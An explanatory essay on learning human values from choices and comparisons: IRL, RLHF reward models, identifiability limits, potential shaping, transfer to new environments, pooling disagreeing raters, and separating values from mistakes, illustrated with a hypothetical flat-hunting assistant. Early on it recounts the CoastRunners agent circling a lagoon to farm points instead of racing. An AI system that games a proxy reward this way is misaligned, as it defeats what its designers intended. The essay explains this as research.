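# Learning human values from observed preferences and features: identifiability and what the features miss

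## How AI systems infer what people value

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers its objective from what people do or say, instead of receiving it from a programmer. The objective is usually a reward function, which gives every situation or outcome a number, with higher numbers for better ones. Training then adjusts the system's policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation, so that its behaviour earns more reward over time. For some tasks, the reward function is easy to specify. Rawat and Rust (2026) give the example of chess in their survey of the field, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Nobody has a comparable rule for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, let alone for giving good advice or finding a flat that someone will be happy to live in.

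Programmers who write a reward by hand therefore tend to use a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for what they care about. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that researchers trained this way to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect performance in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet scored 20 per cent more on average than human players. DeepMind (2020) later treated the target points as a shaping reward, an extra reward meant to guide an agent towards its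 goal, which in this case changed the best policy. Nobody had inferred the score from human behaviour, so the case illustrates a misspecified reward but does not show whether learning from people would do better. OpenAI thought that it might, because an agent that imitated human players would have finished the course, and a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling.

### What a choice reveals

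Economists tried to infer preferences from choices long before AI systems did. Most once held that people choose in pursuit of pleasure, until Vilfredo Pareto objected in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should make do with rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) credits Paul Samuelson with the most radical version of this approach. In 1938 he proposed to "start anew" and define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. On the simplest such definition, a person finds X at least as good as Y if she picks X from a set of options that includes Y. The definition is useful only if her choices are consistent, and the weak axiom of revealed preference states one condition for that: if she picks X when Y is available, she must not on another occasion pick Y and reject X when both are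 available.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen criticised this programme for decades, beginning with *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). According to Osmani's *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, his central criticism is that the weak axiom ignores motives. A dinner guest who would enjoy an apple leaves the last one on the table so as not to look greedy, but takes one when there are several. Her choices violate the axiom, although on both evenings she wants to have some fruit and be polite. In another example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visitor stays at a friend's house for tea rather than going home, but leaves in a hurry on the next visit when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the visitor has learned something about the friend from the menu.

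People can also make the same choice from different motives, and the choice alone doesn't show which motive they had. Sen distinguishes sympathy, where another person's welfare affects one's own, from commitment, where someone acts because she feels she ought to, even if it leaves her worse off. A donation made from sympathy may be the same size and go to the same charity as one made from commitment.

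Few economists fully accepted Samuelson's view, and Samuelson may have had second thoughts too, but the view survives. Hausman (2012) quotes the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who say that "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonyms in the standard approach. Hausman rejects this, but disagrees with Sen about what should replace it. Sen wanted economists to recognise several notions of preference, whereas Hausman argued in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference* (2005) for a single notion, together with a proper analysis of the many factors that determine it. Both agree that choices alone do not settle why a person chose, which matters more for machine learning than their dispute over vocabulary. It helps to distinguish preferences from values. A preference is a ranking of one option over another, which a person states or an observer infers from a choice. A value is what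 the person cares about and would give as a reason for the preference. The dinner guest prefers no apple to the last apple, and she values fruit and courtesy.

### Three routes to a learned objective

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 2000. IRL looks for a reward function under which a person's observed behaviour would earn a high reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that does well under it. The learner in IRL has a record of the situations the person faced and what they did in each, along with a model of how actions change the situation. It tries a reward function, computes the behaviour that would earn the most reward over time, compares that behaviour with the record, and revises the reward function.

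Imitation learning copies a person's actions directly, which is simpler than inferring a reward function, but the reward function is useful when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust draw a parallel with economics, where Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated the preferences of Danish car owners under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. They then used those preferences to predict what people would do under lower taxes, with which Denmark had hardly any experience. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its developers fitted a route preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

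In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, or in some versions rate each reply. A neural network called the reward model learns from these judgements to give each reply a single score, with higher scores for the replies people preferred. It can then score replies that no person has read. Developers train a language model to write replies that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before. The method suits tasks that are hard to specify but easy to judge, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all used it for their chatbots.

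Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng took a third route in 2004, with weights on named features. A feature is a measurable property of an option or outcome: for a driver, say, the speed, the gap to the car in front and the number of lane changes. The designer lists the features, and the reward is their weighted sum,

R = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ,

where φ is the list of feature values and w the list of weights. This form has a convenient consequence. A policy's expected total reward equals the weights multiplied by the feature totals that the policy can expect to accumulate over time. Suppose a learner drives in a way that reproduces the human driver's expected totals. The difference in reward between the two is then w multiplied by zero, whatever the weights are, so the learner does as well as the driver without ever finding out what the driver's weights were. The guarantee lapses if the driver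 also cares about something that is missing from the list, such as not splashing cyclists.

A weighted sum also assumes that the value a person places on one aspect does not depend on the level of another, but a garden may matter more to someone whose rooms are small. More fundamentally, Robert Nozick, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that reasons have no preset weights and that people assign the weights as they deliberate. If he was right, then before some decisions there are no weights for a learner to find.

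Engineers can learn a reward from demonstrations, comparisons or ratings, and can represent it as a weighted sum of features or as a neural network. They have used most of the possible combinations of data and representation.

### From scores to choices

No data contain a reward function directly. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, a programme of work by a doctoral researcher at Oxford, draws the consequence that every method needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's choices depend on what the person values. The simplest assumption is that people always take the best option, but then a single slip is enough to refute the true reward function. Most methods allow for noise instead. RLHF commonly uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone picks A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

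P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that a person picks A is 50 per cent. If A scores 1 point more than B, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73 per cent. A gap of 2 gives 88 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, so if people pick A over B in 73 cases out of 100, the fitted gap is about 1. The choices don't determine the level of the scores, because scores of 5 and 4 predict exactly the same choices as 1 and 0.

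For more than two options the usual assumption is a Boltzmann-rational chooser, who picks each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score:

P(i) = e^(β·r(i)) / Σⱼ e^(β·r(j)).

The number β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always picking the best. With β = 1 and three options that score 2, 1 and 0, she picks them about 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time. With β = 1 and two options, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. When one action leads to others, as in driving, the expected total reward that follows the action replaces r.

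The noise can represent human error, but economists derived the same formula without assuming any error, as Rawat and Rust explain. In the economists' models, the person always takes the best option but knows things the observer does not, so the choices look random to the observer. If these hidden influences follow a particular bell-like curve, the extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities have exactly the Boltzmann form. The same equation therefore describes both a person who makes mistakes and a person with private reasons, although an assistant ought to correct for the mistakes and respect the reasons.

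### Ana's flats

Imagine an AI assistant that helps Ana look for a flat. It records which flats she picks from those on offer, and for each flat it has the rent, the size and whether there is a garden. From her choices it fits a reward function of the form

R = w₁·rent + w₂·size + w₃·garden,

and it will then search the market on her behalf. Ana wants to live near her mother. The listings do not record this, and she has not mentioned it. As it happens, every flat offered near her mother also has a garden.

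One of several things that could go wrong is that the data fit more than one objective. Suppose the listings did include the distance to Ana's mother, and that Ana had only ever compared garden flats near her mother with flats further away that had no garden. Either a love of gardens or a wish to be near her family would explain her choices, and a thousand more comparisons of the same sort would not show which was right. Statisticians call an objective identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely, so Ana's objective is not identifiable from comparisons like these.

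The assistant could also be wrong about how Ana chooses. Perhaps she turned down a large flat because she misread the rent, or because a friend badly wanted it and Ana let her have it. A learner that treats every choice as a noisy attempt to get the best flat may conclude that she dislikes space. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* points out that many IRL algorithms assume people discount the future at a constant rate. A real person may instead discount hyperbolically, which gives immediate outcomes extra weight and leads to plans that she later reverses. Nobody expects a behavioural model to be exactly right, so it is important to know how much a small error in the model distorts the learned reward. The agenda says that researchers should probably give up on IRL if small errors in the model produce large errors in the reward.

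The listings also don't record how close each flat is to Ana's mother, and no combination of weights on rent, size and garden can express that preference. The garden column does predict her choices, so the fitting procedure will use it, and the garden weight is likely to include some or all of her preference for living near her mother. This is proxy substitution, in which a correlated feature takes the place of what the person values. The error may never show while the assistant chooses among flats like those she has already seen. Once it searches the whole city, it could recommend a flat with a splendid garden an hour and a half from her mother.

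These problems can occur together, and they look similar from the outside because each leads the assistant to recommend a flat that Ana does not want. But they need different fixes. Better-chosen offers would separate the effect of gardens on Ana's choices from the effect of family, if the listings recorded both. A better model of how people choose would correct the misread rent. Neither helps much with the missing column until somebody asks Ana why she keeps picking those flats.

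### Kinds of evidence

Mathematicians can prove that no amount of a given type of data would distinguish two objectives, or that optimising an incomplete objective must eventually do harm. These proofs hold only under stated assumptions, and they do not establish how often real choices meet those assumptions. No measurement can settle whether a list of features, however long, could stand in for what a person values, which is a question for philosophical argument.

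Experiments in which people teach a machine show how real teachers demonstrate, compare and correct. But the experimenter seldom knows for certain what the participants value, and so has little to check the learned objective against. Other researchers write the true reward function themselves, hide it from the learner and measure how far the learned one differs from it. This gives them an exact answer, but in a world much simpler than Ana's.

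Auditors examine the preference data and reward models that developers train with, and can find, for example, whether a longer reply scores higher than a shorter one with the same content. An audit does not by itself establish how a system trained on those scores will behave. For that, researchers have to observe recommenders and chatbots in use, where the stakes are real and so many things change at once that it is hard to trace a bad outcome back to the learned objective.

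## Theory: what unlimited choice data would still leave open

Suppose that Ana's assistant has exactly the right model of how she chooses, so it allows perfectly for her mistakes and false beliefs, which are a separate problem. Suppose also that she never tires of comparing flats, so the assistant can learn the true probability of every choice. If the assistant still cannot work something out, the information is not in her choices.

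### Two weights and one equation

Suppose the listings now show whether a flat is near Ana's mother. Give a garden the weight a and nearness the weight b, and suppose again that every flat near her mother has a garden, while the flats further out that Ana has seen have none. When Ana compares a nearby garden flat with an otherwise equal flat that has neither advantage, she picks the first with probability σ(a + b) under the Bradley–Terry model. She picks it in 88 per cent of cases, so a + b = 2, but such comparisons can't show how much of the 2 comes from the garden and how much from nearness.

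Then Ana's mother moves to a part of town where the flats have no gardens. The assistant has to choose between a flat near her mother without a garden and a distant flat with one. The model predicts that Ana will pick the flat near her mother with probability σ(b − a), which depends entirely on how the weight is split between having a garden (a) and being near her mother (b).

| Garden weight a | Nearness weight b | Old choice: both advantages over neither | New choice: near without a garden over far with one |
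|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 88% | 27% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 88% | 73% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 88% |

These figures assume that neither weight is negative. If Ana might dislike gardens, perhaps because of hay fever, a could be −3 and b could be 5, and the top of the range would rise from 88 to almost 100 per cent.

The same algebra applies to any number of features. The probability of choosing A over B gives the number w·(φ(A) − φ(B)), which is one linear equation in the weights. Repeating the comparison makes the estimate of that number more precise but adds no equation. To find n weights, the assistant needs n comparisons whose feature differences are linearly independent, meaning none is a linear combination of the others. In Ana's case, one more comparison would be enough. If she chose between a nearby flat and a distant one, both without a garden, and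 took the nearby one 73 per cent of the time, then b = 1 and so a = 1. This comparison is easy to get if such flats exist and somebody knows to show them to her.

Even a perfect set of offers leaves another ambiguity. The weights appear in the Boltzmann formula only in the product β·w, so doubling every weight and halving β, her reliability, does not change her choice probabilities. The data therefore cannot distinguish someone with strong preferences who chooses carelessly from someone with mild preferences who chooses carefully. Most theorems in this area assume β is known or measure reward in units that absorb it.

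### Rewards that cancel out over time

Each of Ana's comparisons is a single choice. IRL usually deals with behaviour over many steps, where an action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for what it leads to, and the learner observes only the action.

In the paper that introduced IRL, Ng and Russell observed that a constant reward function, such as zero everywhere, makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with whatever the person did. They also worked out the full set of reward functions compatible with an optimal policy, but only for rewards that depend solely on the current state, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The constant reward is fairly easy to exclude by assuming that people who are indifferent between actions sometimes take each of them. Under this assumption, a woman who cycles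 to work by the same route every morning is evidently not indifferent between routes.

Potential shaping is harder to get rid of. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described it in 1999 as a way to help reinforcement learning along without changing what the agent ends up doing. Write R(s, a, s′) for the reward that a person receives when action a takes them from state s to state s′, and let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the factor by which they discount each further step into the future. Now give every state an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward to

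R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted total changes by

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)) + …

The sum telescopes because the positive term in each bracket cancels the negative term in the next. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains, and γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero as n grows, so the new total is the old total minus Φ(s₀). The person's choices can't change the starting state, so every policy loses the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

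Suppose that Ana's only reward is 10 for moving into a flat, and that γ = 0.9. A viewing followed by a move is then worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. We can alter the reward function by giving the state "at a viewing" a potential of 5 and every other state a potential of 0. Going to a viewing now earns 4.5 (0.9 × 5) and moving in afterwards earns 5 (10 − 5), for a total of 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. If she leaves the viewing without a flat, she earns −5, and the total is 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. Both totals are the same as under the original reward function. Under the original, Ana wants somewhere to live, whereas under the altered one she enjoys viewings and hates leaving them without a flat. She would always behave the same way under both, but would give different reasons for what she does.

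Noise in Ana's choices does not help distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives a short proof for people who choose by a Boltzmann-type formula. Shaping shifts the value of every action available in a state by the same amount, and the choice probabilities depend only on differences between those values, so the probabilities do not change. Kang also states the converse for rewards that depend on the state and the action, which is that two reward functions that produce the same choice probabilities in the same environment can differ only by shaping.

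Econometricians reached this negative result before IRL researchers did. In their dynamic discrete choice models, a bus company, for example, decides each month whether to replace an engine, and the economist infers its costs from those decisions. Rawat and Rust trace that result to Hotz and Miller (1993), Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), and Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with the proof that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity. Cao and colleagues (2021) later proved the corresponding theorem for IRL.

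Counting unknowns shows how large the ambiguity is. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function that depends on the state and the action consists of 40 numbers. Behaviour consists of 4 probabilities in each state, which must add up to 1, so it supplies only 30 independent numbers. This leaves 10 numbers undetermined, one for each state, which is also how many numbers a potential function has.

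Rawat and Rust give an extreme example of that gap. They set the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, r̂(s, a) = log π(a|s). In their model, this reward function fits any person's behaviour perfectly, and it differs from the true reward only by shaping, with the value of each state as the potential. Under r̂ the future is worth nothing, because the immediate rewards already account for all the person's foresight. Choice data therefore can't distinguish someone who saves for years to buy a house from someone who enjoys putting money in the bank.

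### Sorting reward functions into classes

Different kinds of data leave different things open about the reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) provides a common way to compare them. It treats a data source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns what a learner would observe, given unlimited data, if that reward function were the true one. For demonstrations, f returns a policy, and for comparisons, it returns the probability of each answer. Two reward functions belong to the same class if f returns the same thing for both. A learner can find the right class, but the data give no grounds for choosing among its members.

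A data source can be treated as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data it would produce. A use of the learned reward is also a function, g, which might return the best policy. The ambiguity left by the data is harmless for that use if any two reward functions with the same value of f also have the same value of g. A data source can therefore be good enough for a given purpose without determining the reward function completely.

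Skalse and colleagues describe the classes using other changes to the reward besides shaping. One is redistribution, which changes the rewards for an action's possible next states in any way that keeps their average the same. The rewards of transitions that never occur may also be free to vary, either because the transition is impossible or because its starting state can't be reached. In the table below, a trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions from a starting state, and a fragment is any finite piece of one. In the Boltzmann rows, β is known.

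| Unlimited data on | What the data fix | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour, with every optimal action taken some of the time | Which actions are best in each state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
| Boltzmann behaviour | How much better each action is than the others in the same state | Potential shaping; redistribution between outcomes |
| Boltzmann comparisons of fragments | The reward of every possible transition | The rewards of impossible transitions |
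| Boltzmann comparisons of trajectories | Differences in total reward between trajectories | Potential shaping with equal Φ at all starting states; the rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | The order of their totals | Multiplication by a positive constant; the rewards of impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero |
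| Error-free comparisons of trajectories | The order of their totals | At least potential shaping with equal Φ at all starting states, multiplication by a positive constant, and the rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Error-free choices between lotteries over trajectories | The order of their expected totals | Potential shaping with equal Φ at all starting states; multiplication by a positive constant; the rewards of unreachable transitions |

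The telescoping sum explains the conditions on Φ. Shaping lowers a trajectory's total by Φ(s₀), so comparing trajectories that start in states with different potentials would reveal the difference. Comparing fragments reveals even more, because a fragment stops after n steps, before γⁿΦ(sₙ) has become negligible. The learner can even compare a single transition with an empty fragment, in which nothing happens, to determine that transition's reward directly. This works only if people judge a clip by the sum of the rewards within it, which Knox and colleagues have questioned.

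Noisy choices can reveal more than perfect ones. Someone who never erred would pick the better flat every time, whether it was slightly or vastly better. A Boltzmann chooser errs less often as the difference in value grows, so we can infer the size of the difference from how often she errs. This extra information comes from the formula for the noise as much as from the choices, and Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise would not provide it. A learner that applies the Boltzmann formula to people whose errors follow some other pattern will still produce estimates of these differences, but there would be no reason to believe them.

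The size of the gaps between scores matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose Ana always prefers flat A to flat B and flat B to flat C. Scores of 10, 9 and 0 fit that ranking, and so do scores of 10, 1 and 0. If she is offered either B for certain or a coin toss between A and C, the toss is worth 5 on average, so she should take B if her scores are 10, 9 and 0 but choose the toss if they are 10, 1 and 0. Choices between lotteries therefore reveal the relative sizes of the gaps, as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s.

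Most of these ambiguities don't matter if the learner only has to find the best policy in the environment where it collected the data. Skalse and colleagues find that nearly every data source in their catalogue is sufficient for this, except error-free comparisons, because of cases like the coin toss. Data on optimal behaviour are sufficient too, but they reveal little about which of two imperfect policies is better, and reinforcement learning often fails to reach the best policy. Shaping, by contrast, preserves the ranking of all policies.

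Skalse and Abate point out that whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the inferred reward is for. A programmer who uses IRL to imitate a driver doesn't need to care whether the reward matches the driver's real motives, as long as the car drives well. But anyone who wants to know what a person values needs to distinguish the woman who wants a home from the woman who enjoys viewings.

### Taking a reward function somewhere new

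A learned reward function is supposed to still apply when circumstances change, as with the Danish car owners, but such a change also makes the ambiguity dangerous.

Suppose landlords in Ana's city accept half of all applications, and an acceptance is worth 2 to her and a refusal 0. Applying is then worth 1 on average. A reward function that gives −8 for an acceptance and 10 for a refusal also averages 1, so it predicts she will apply just as often. Now she moves to a town where landlords accept 90% of applications. Under her true reward function, applying is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Under the other, it is worth 0.9 × (−8) + 0.1 × 10 = −6.2. An assistant that had learned the second function would therefore avoid applying for flats.

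We know enough about people to reject the idea that Ana enjoys refusals that much, but nothing in the record of her applications excludes it, and we might not reject a less absurd candidate. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, whatever average reward we choose for each action in the new environment, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and also produces those averages wherever the transition probabilities have changed. With two possible outcomes, this is because the old and new averages give two equations in two unknowns, the outcomes' rewards, and these have a solution whenever the probabilities differ. Behaviour alone therefore guarantees nothing about the new environment. Direct comparisons of outcomes would have caught the error in this example, because Ana could have said whether she preferred being accepted or refused.

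The theorem relies on rewards that depend on the outcome of an action. Economists often assume rewards that depend only on the state and the action, which excludes redistribution, but then shaping does the damage. The shaping term in such a reward has to use the average potential of the next state under the old probabilities p:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γEₚ[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

If q stands for the new probabilities, the same function equals

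[r(s, a) + γE_q[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)] + γ(Eₚ[Φ(s′)] − E_q[Φ(s′)]).

The part in square brackets is ordinary shaping in the new environment, so it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The remainder acts as a spurious bonus or penalty that differs by action and can be as large as Φ allows. Suppose an action used to lead half the time to a state with a potential of 100, now leads there nine times in ten, and otherwise leads to states with a potential of 0. With γ = 0.9, the remainder is 0.9 × (50 − 90) = −36. Shaping written in terms of actual outcomes, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), leaves no such remainder because its sum telescopes whatever the transition probabilities are, so it can safely be moved to a new environment as long as γ stays the same.

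### Watching people in more than one environment

One remedy is to observe the same person in environments with different transition probabilities. A wrong reward function that fits the first environment differs from the true one by shaping under that environment's probabilities. To fit the second environment too, the same difference must also be shaping under the second environment's probabilities. If the two sets of probabilities differ enough, only a constant meets both conditions, so the reward function is identified up to a constant. Rawat and Rust report this as a theorem of Cao and colleagues. They also report a result by Rolland and colleagues (2022) that gives conditions under which a reward transfers to a new environment even though the data do not fully identify it. Observing several people can help too. Yao and colleagues (2024) showed that experts who share a reward function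 but plan over different horizons reveal both the rewards and the discount factors.

Ana's mother's move was an experiment of this sort. If the assistant had waited to see which flats Ana looked at afterwards, it would have learned how the 2 is divided. The method works only if Ana's reward function stays the same while her surroundings change, and the example of the visitor who fled from the offer of cocaine gives some reason to doubt that it does.

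Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which environments to request demonstrations in when demonstrations are hard to obtain. Their learner has a fixed list of environments and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In each environment, some directions in the space of weights affect the expert's behaviour and others do not. The learner cycles through the list until its estimate is roughly right, then repeatedly requests a demonstration in the environment that would be most informative about the directions where its estimate is least certain. The error across the list then falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on how many environments the list contains.

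In one test the learner faced 100 random mazes, each with three goal squares of unknown value. A version that skipped the preliminary cycling did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did after 100. This version often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert wandered at random in those mazes, which showed that all the squares within reach were worth the same.

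Another test separates the benefit of having several environments from the benefit of choosing among them. After 100 demonstrations in a single environment, the learned reward had a worst-case loss of 0.18 on 1,000 new environments. Cycling through ten varied environments cut this to 0.032, and active choice cut it only slightly further, to 0.029. Active choice helped more when some of the available environments were near-duplicates and others were very unusual. The losses were then 0.24 for a single environment, 0.20 for cycling and 0.13 for active choice.

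All these experts were simulations that followed the assumed behavioural model exactly, in worlds with at most 49 states. Even in theory, a bias remains for environments outside the list. If a new environment depends on a direction in the weights that no listed environment reveals, more demonstrations won't reduce the error, but a better list of environments will. An engineer can also rearrange a maze easily, whereas Ana's assistant can only choose which of the flats available to let it shows her.

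### Settling the matter by assumption

Econometricians more often pick one action in each state, called the anchor action, and assume its reward is known, usually zero. This supplies the one missing number per state. In the bus company's case, the anchor action is replacing the engine, because the economist knows what an engine costs.

Kang sets out how the rest follows. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and V(s) the value of being in s, both including everything that comes afterwards, and let a₀ be the anchor. The logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities gives the difference between the two Q values, so it is enough to find Q for the anchor. Since the anchor's own reward is zero, V must satisfy

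V(s) = γE[V(s′) | s, a₀] − log π(a₀|s).

The economist observes or assumes everything in this equation except V, and because γ is less than 1, the equation has exactly one solution. The economist can then use V to calculate Q for the anchor action, Q for every other action, and finally the rewards, r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)].

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call the same assumption far from innocuous. The two descriptions are compatible because a false anchor does not limit the behaviour the model can fit, and so never shows up as a poor fit. It does select the wrong reward function from those that fit equally well, but the error appears only when someone uses that function to predict behaviour under new conditions. For example, if Ana's assistant assumed that staying in her present flat is always worth zero, it would misjudge her preferences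 once the bedroom became damp.

Some anchors are easier to believe. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people who read fiction in instalments. Readers can stop at any point, and the researchers assumed that stopping, and everything after it, has zero reward. This assumption let them separate the value of the current chapter from the value a reader expects from later ones, and estimate what would happen if the publisher moved the paywalls.

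Fu and colleagues (2018) tried to learn the division between reward and potential from the data. They trained a network whose output has the form g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), hoping that g would match the true reward and h would capture the shaping. They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot and disabled two of its legs after training. A policy that imitated the original demonstrations failed completely, while the robot that used the learned reward worked out how to crawl. Kang shows that the division can be trusted only if the reward depends on the state alone, actions have deterministic outcomes, the states connect in the right way, and training reaches an exact equilibrium. If any of these conditions fails, the ambiguity returns. The first condition is a strong assumption about people, who often care how they reached a state.

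The more recent *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) assumes a normalisation and compares how accurately two procedures carry the resulting reward to a new environment. The obvious procedure estimates the reward in the old environment and then plans in the new one as if the estimate were exact, so errors in the estimate carry over into the plan. The alternative solves for both environments at once, which removes the main effect of those errors, and it performed better in a simulator of sepsis treatment. If the normalisation is wrong, however, the alternative will only estimate the wrong reward function more precisely.

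Sometimes none of this is necessary, because every candidate gives the same answer. All the splits of Ana's weights give the same prediction for any choice between homes that each have both a garden and nearness to her mother, or neither. Rawat and Rust point to econometric work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and by van der Laan and colleagues (2026) that identifies classes of predictions with this property. An assistant could work out the best choice under each surviving candidate, act when the result is the same and ask Ana when it differs. It would have good reason to ask about the flat near her mother without a garden, where the candidates' answers range from 12 to 88 per cent.

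### Pooling people who disagree

In RLHF, the judgements come from many people, but most reward models give each reply a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) use the term hidden context for anything missing from the data that affects a judgement, including who made it. They showed that fitting one set of scores to data with hidden context ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another.

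The reason lies in how the fitting works. When the data contain every pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores satisfy, for each option i,

Σⱼ σ(r(i) − r(j)) = Σⱼ (share of people who pick i over j).

The right-hand side is the option's Borda count divided by the number of voters. The left-hand side is larger for options with higher scores, so ranking the options by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

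In a hypothetical example, tenants compare three flats: a top-floor flat with a view, a bright ground-floor flat and a dark ground-floor flat. Sixty per cent of tenants rank them in that order. The other 40 per cent cannot manage stairs, so they prefer the bright flat to the dark one and put the top-floor flat last. The top-floor flat beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, so its win rates sum to 1.2. The bright flat beats the top-floor flat 40 per cent of the time and always beats the dark flat, so its win rates sum to 1.4. The fitted scores are about 1.5 for the bright flat, 1.2 for the top-floor flat and 0 for the dark flat. The model therefore predicts that 42 per cent of tenants would choose the top-floor flat over the bright one, but 60 per cent would.

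The scores are wrong about what each group wants, and unlimited data would not improve them, though the bright flat may well be the fairest choice if everyone has to share one. The ranking also depends on which pairs the developers collected, because the equation above holds only if every pair appears equally often.

A developer might respond by fitting several types of person, each with its own scores. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a result, credited to Qin and colleagues, that when annotators differ, pairwise choices cannot identify the distribution of preferences, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more responses. Suppose half the people in one town rank the centre first, the suburbs second and the villages last, and the other half have the opposite order. In a second town, half rank the suburbs first, the centre second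 and the villages last, and the other half again have the opposite order. Every pairwise comparison in both towns splits 50–50, so no number of anonymous comparisons would tell the towns apart. Yet if a council builds in the suburbs, everyone in the first town gets their second choice, while in the second town half get their favourite and half get their least favourite.

Asking each person to rank all three places distinguishes the two towns, since nobody in the first town puts the suburbs first and nobody in the second puts the centre first. Developers can also distinguish them using pairwise comparisons if they record which comparisons came from the same person. In the first town, anyone who prefers the centre to the suburbs also prefers the suburbs to the villages, whereas in the second town such a person prefers the villages to the suburbs. The obstacle arises when each comparison is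 recorded without a link to the person's other answers.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) use records of that kind in *Capturing Human Preferences with Reward Features*. They learn general features from many raters and represent each person's reward as a weighted sum of those features. For a new user, the system keeps the features and fits only the weights, so it can adapt quickly even to someone whose preferences did not appear in the training data. They also derive an error bound that depends on the number of raters as well as the number of examples. In experiments with language models, the method's advantage over a single shared reward model grew with the number of raters and with how much they disagreed.

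This deals with the tenants who cannot manage stairs, provided that the learned features include something like stairs. But for each new user, the system has to solve the same equations as Ana's assistant. If two features always rise and fall together in the user's comparisons, her choices determine only the sum of their weights.

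## Theory: telling values apart from mistakes and false beliefs

An assistant with a perfect model of how Ana chooses would know which of her choices were mistakes. Real assistants don't have such a model, so they have to infer both what she wants and how well she pursues it from the same choices.

### One blunder, many explanations

Suppose a chess player moves her queen to a square where a bishop can take it, and loses. Most onlookers would say she wanted to win but overlooked the bishop. Their explanation combines a goal with a flawed way of pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing behaviour alone isn't enough to separate the two.

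Armstrong and Mindermann call the way a person pursues a goal a planner. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, biases and blind spots. A pair (p, R) explains the policy π if p(R) = π. They consider the best case for the observer, in which it already knows π, which here means knowing what the player would do in every possible position. Watching more games would therefore add nothing. Watching her in new environments wouldn't help either, although it does help with potential shaping.

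All of these pairs fit her policy perfectly:

| Planner | Reward | What the blunder was |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled, but sometimes overlooks a bishop | Winning is good | A mistake |
| Always takes the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move she actually makes, 0 for any other | Exactly what she wanted |
| Always takes the move with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move she actually makes, 0 for any other | The worst move available, like all her others |
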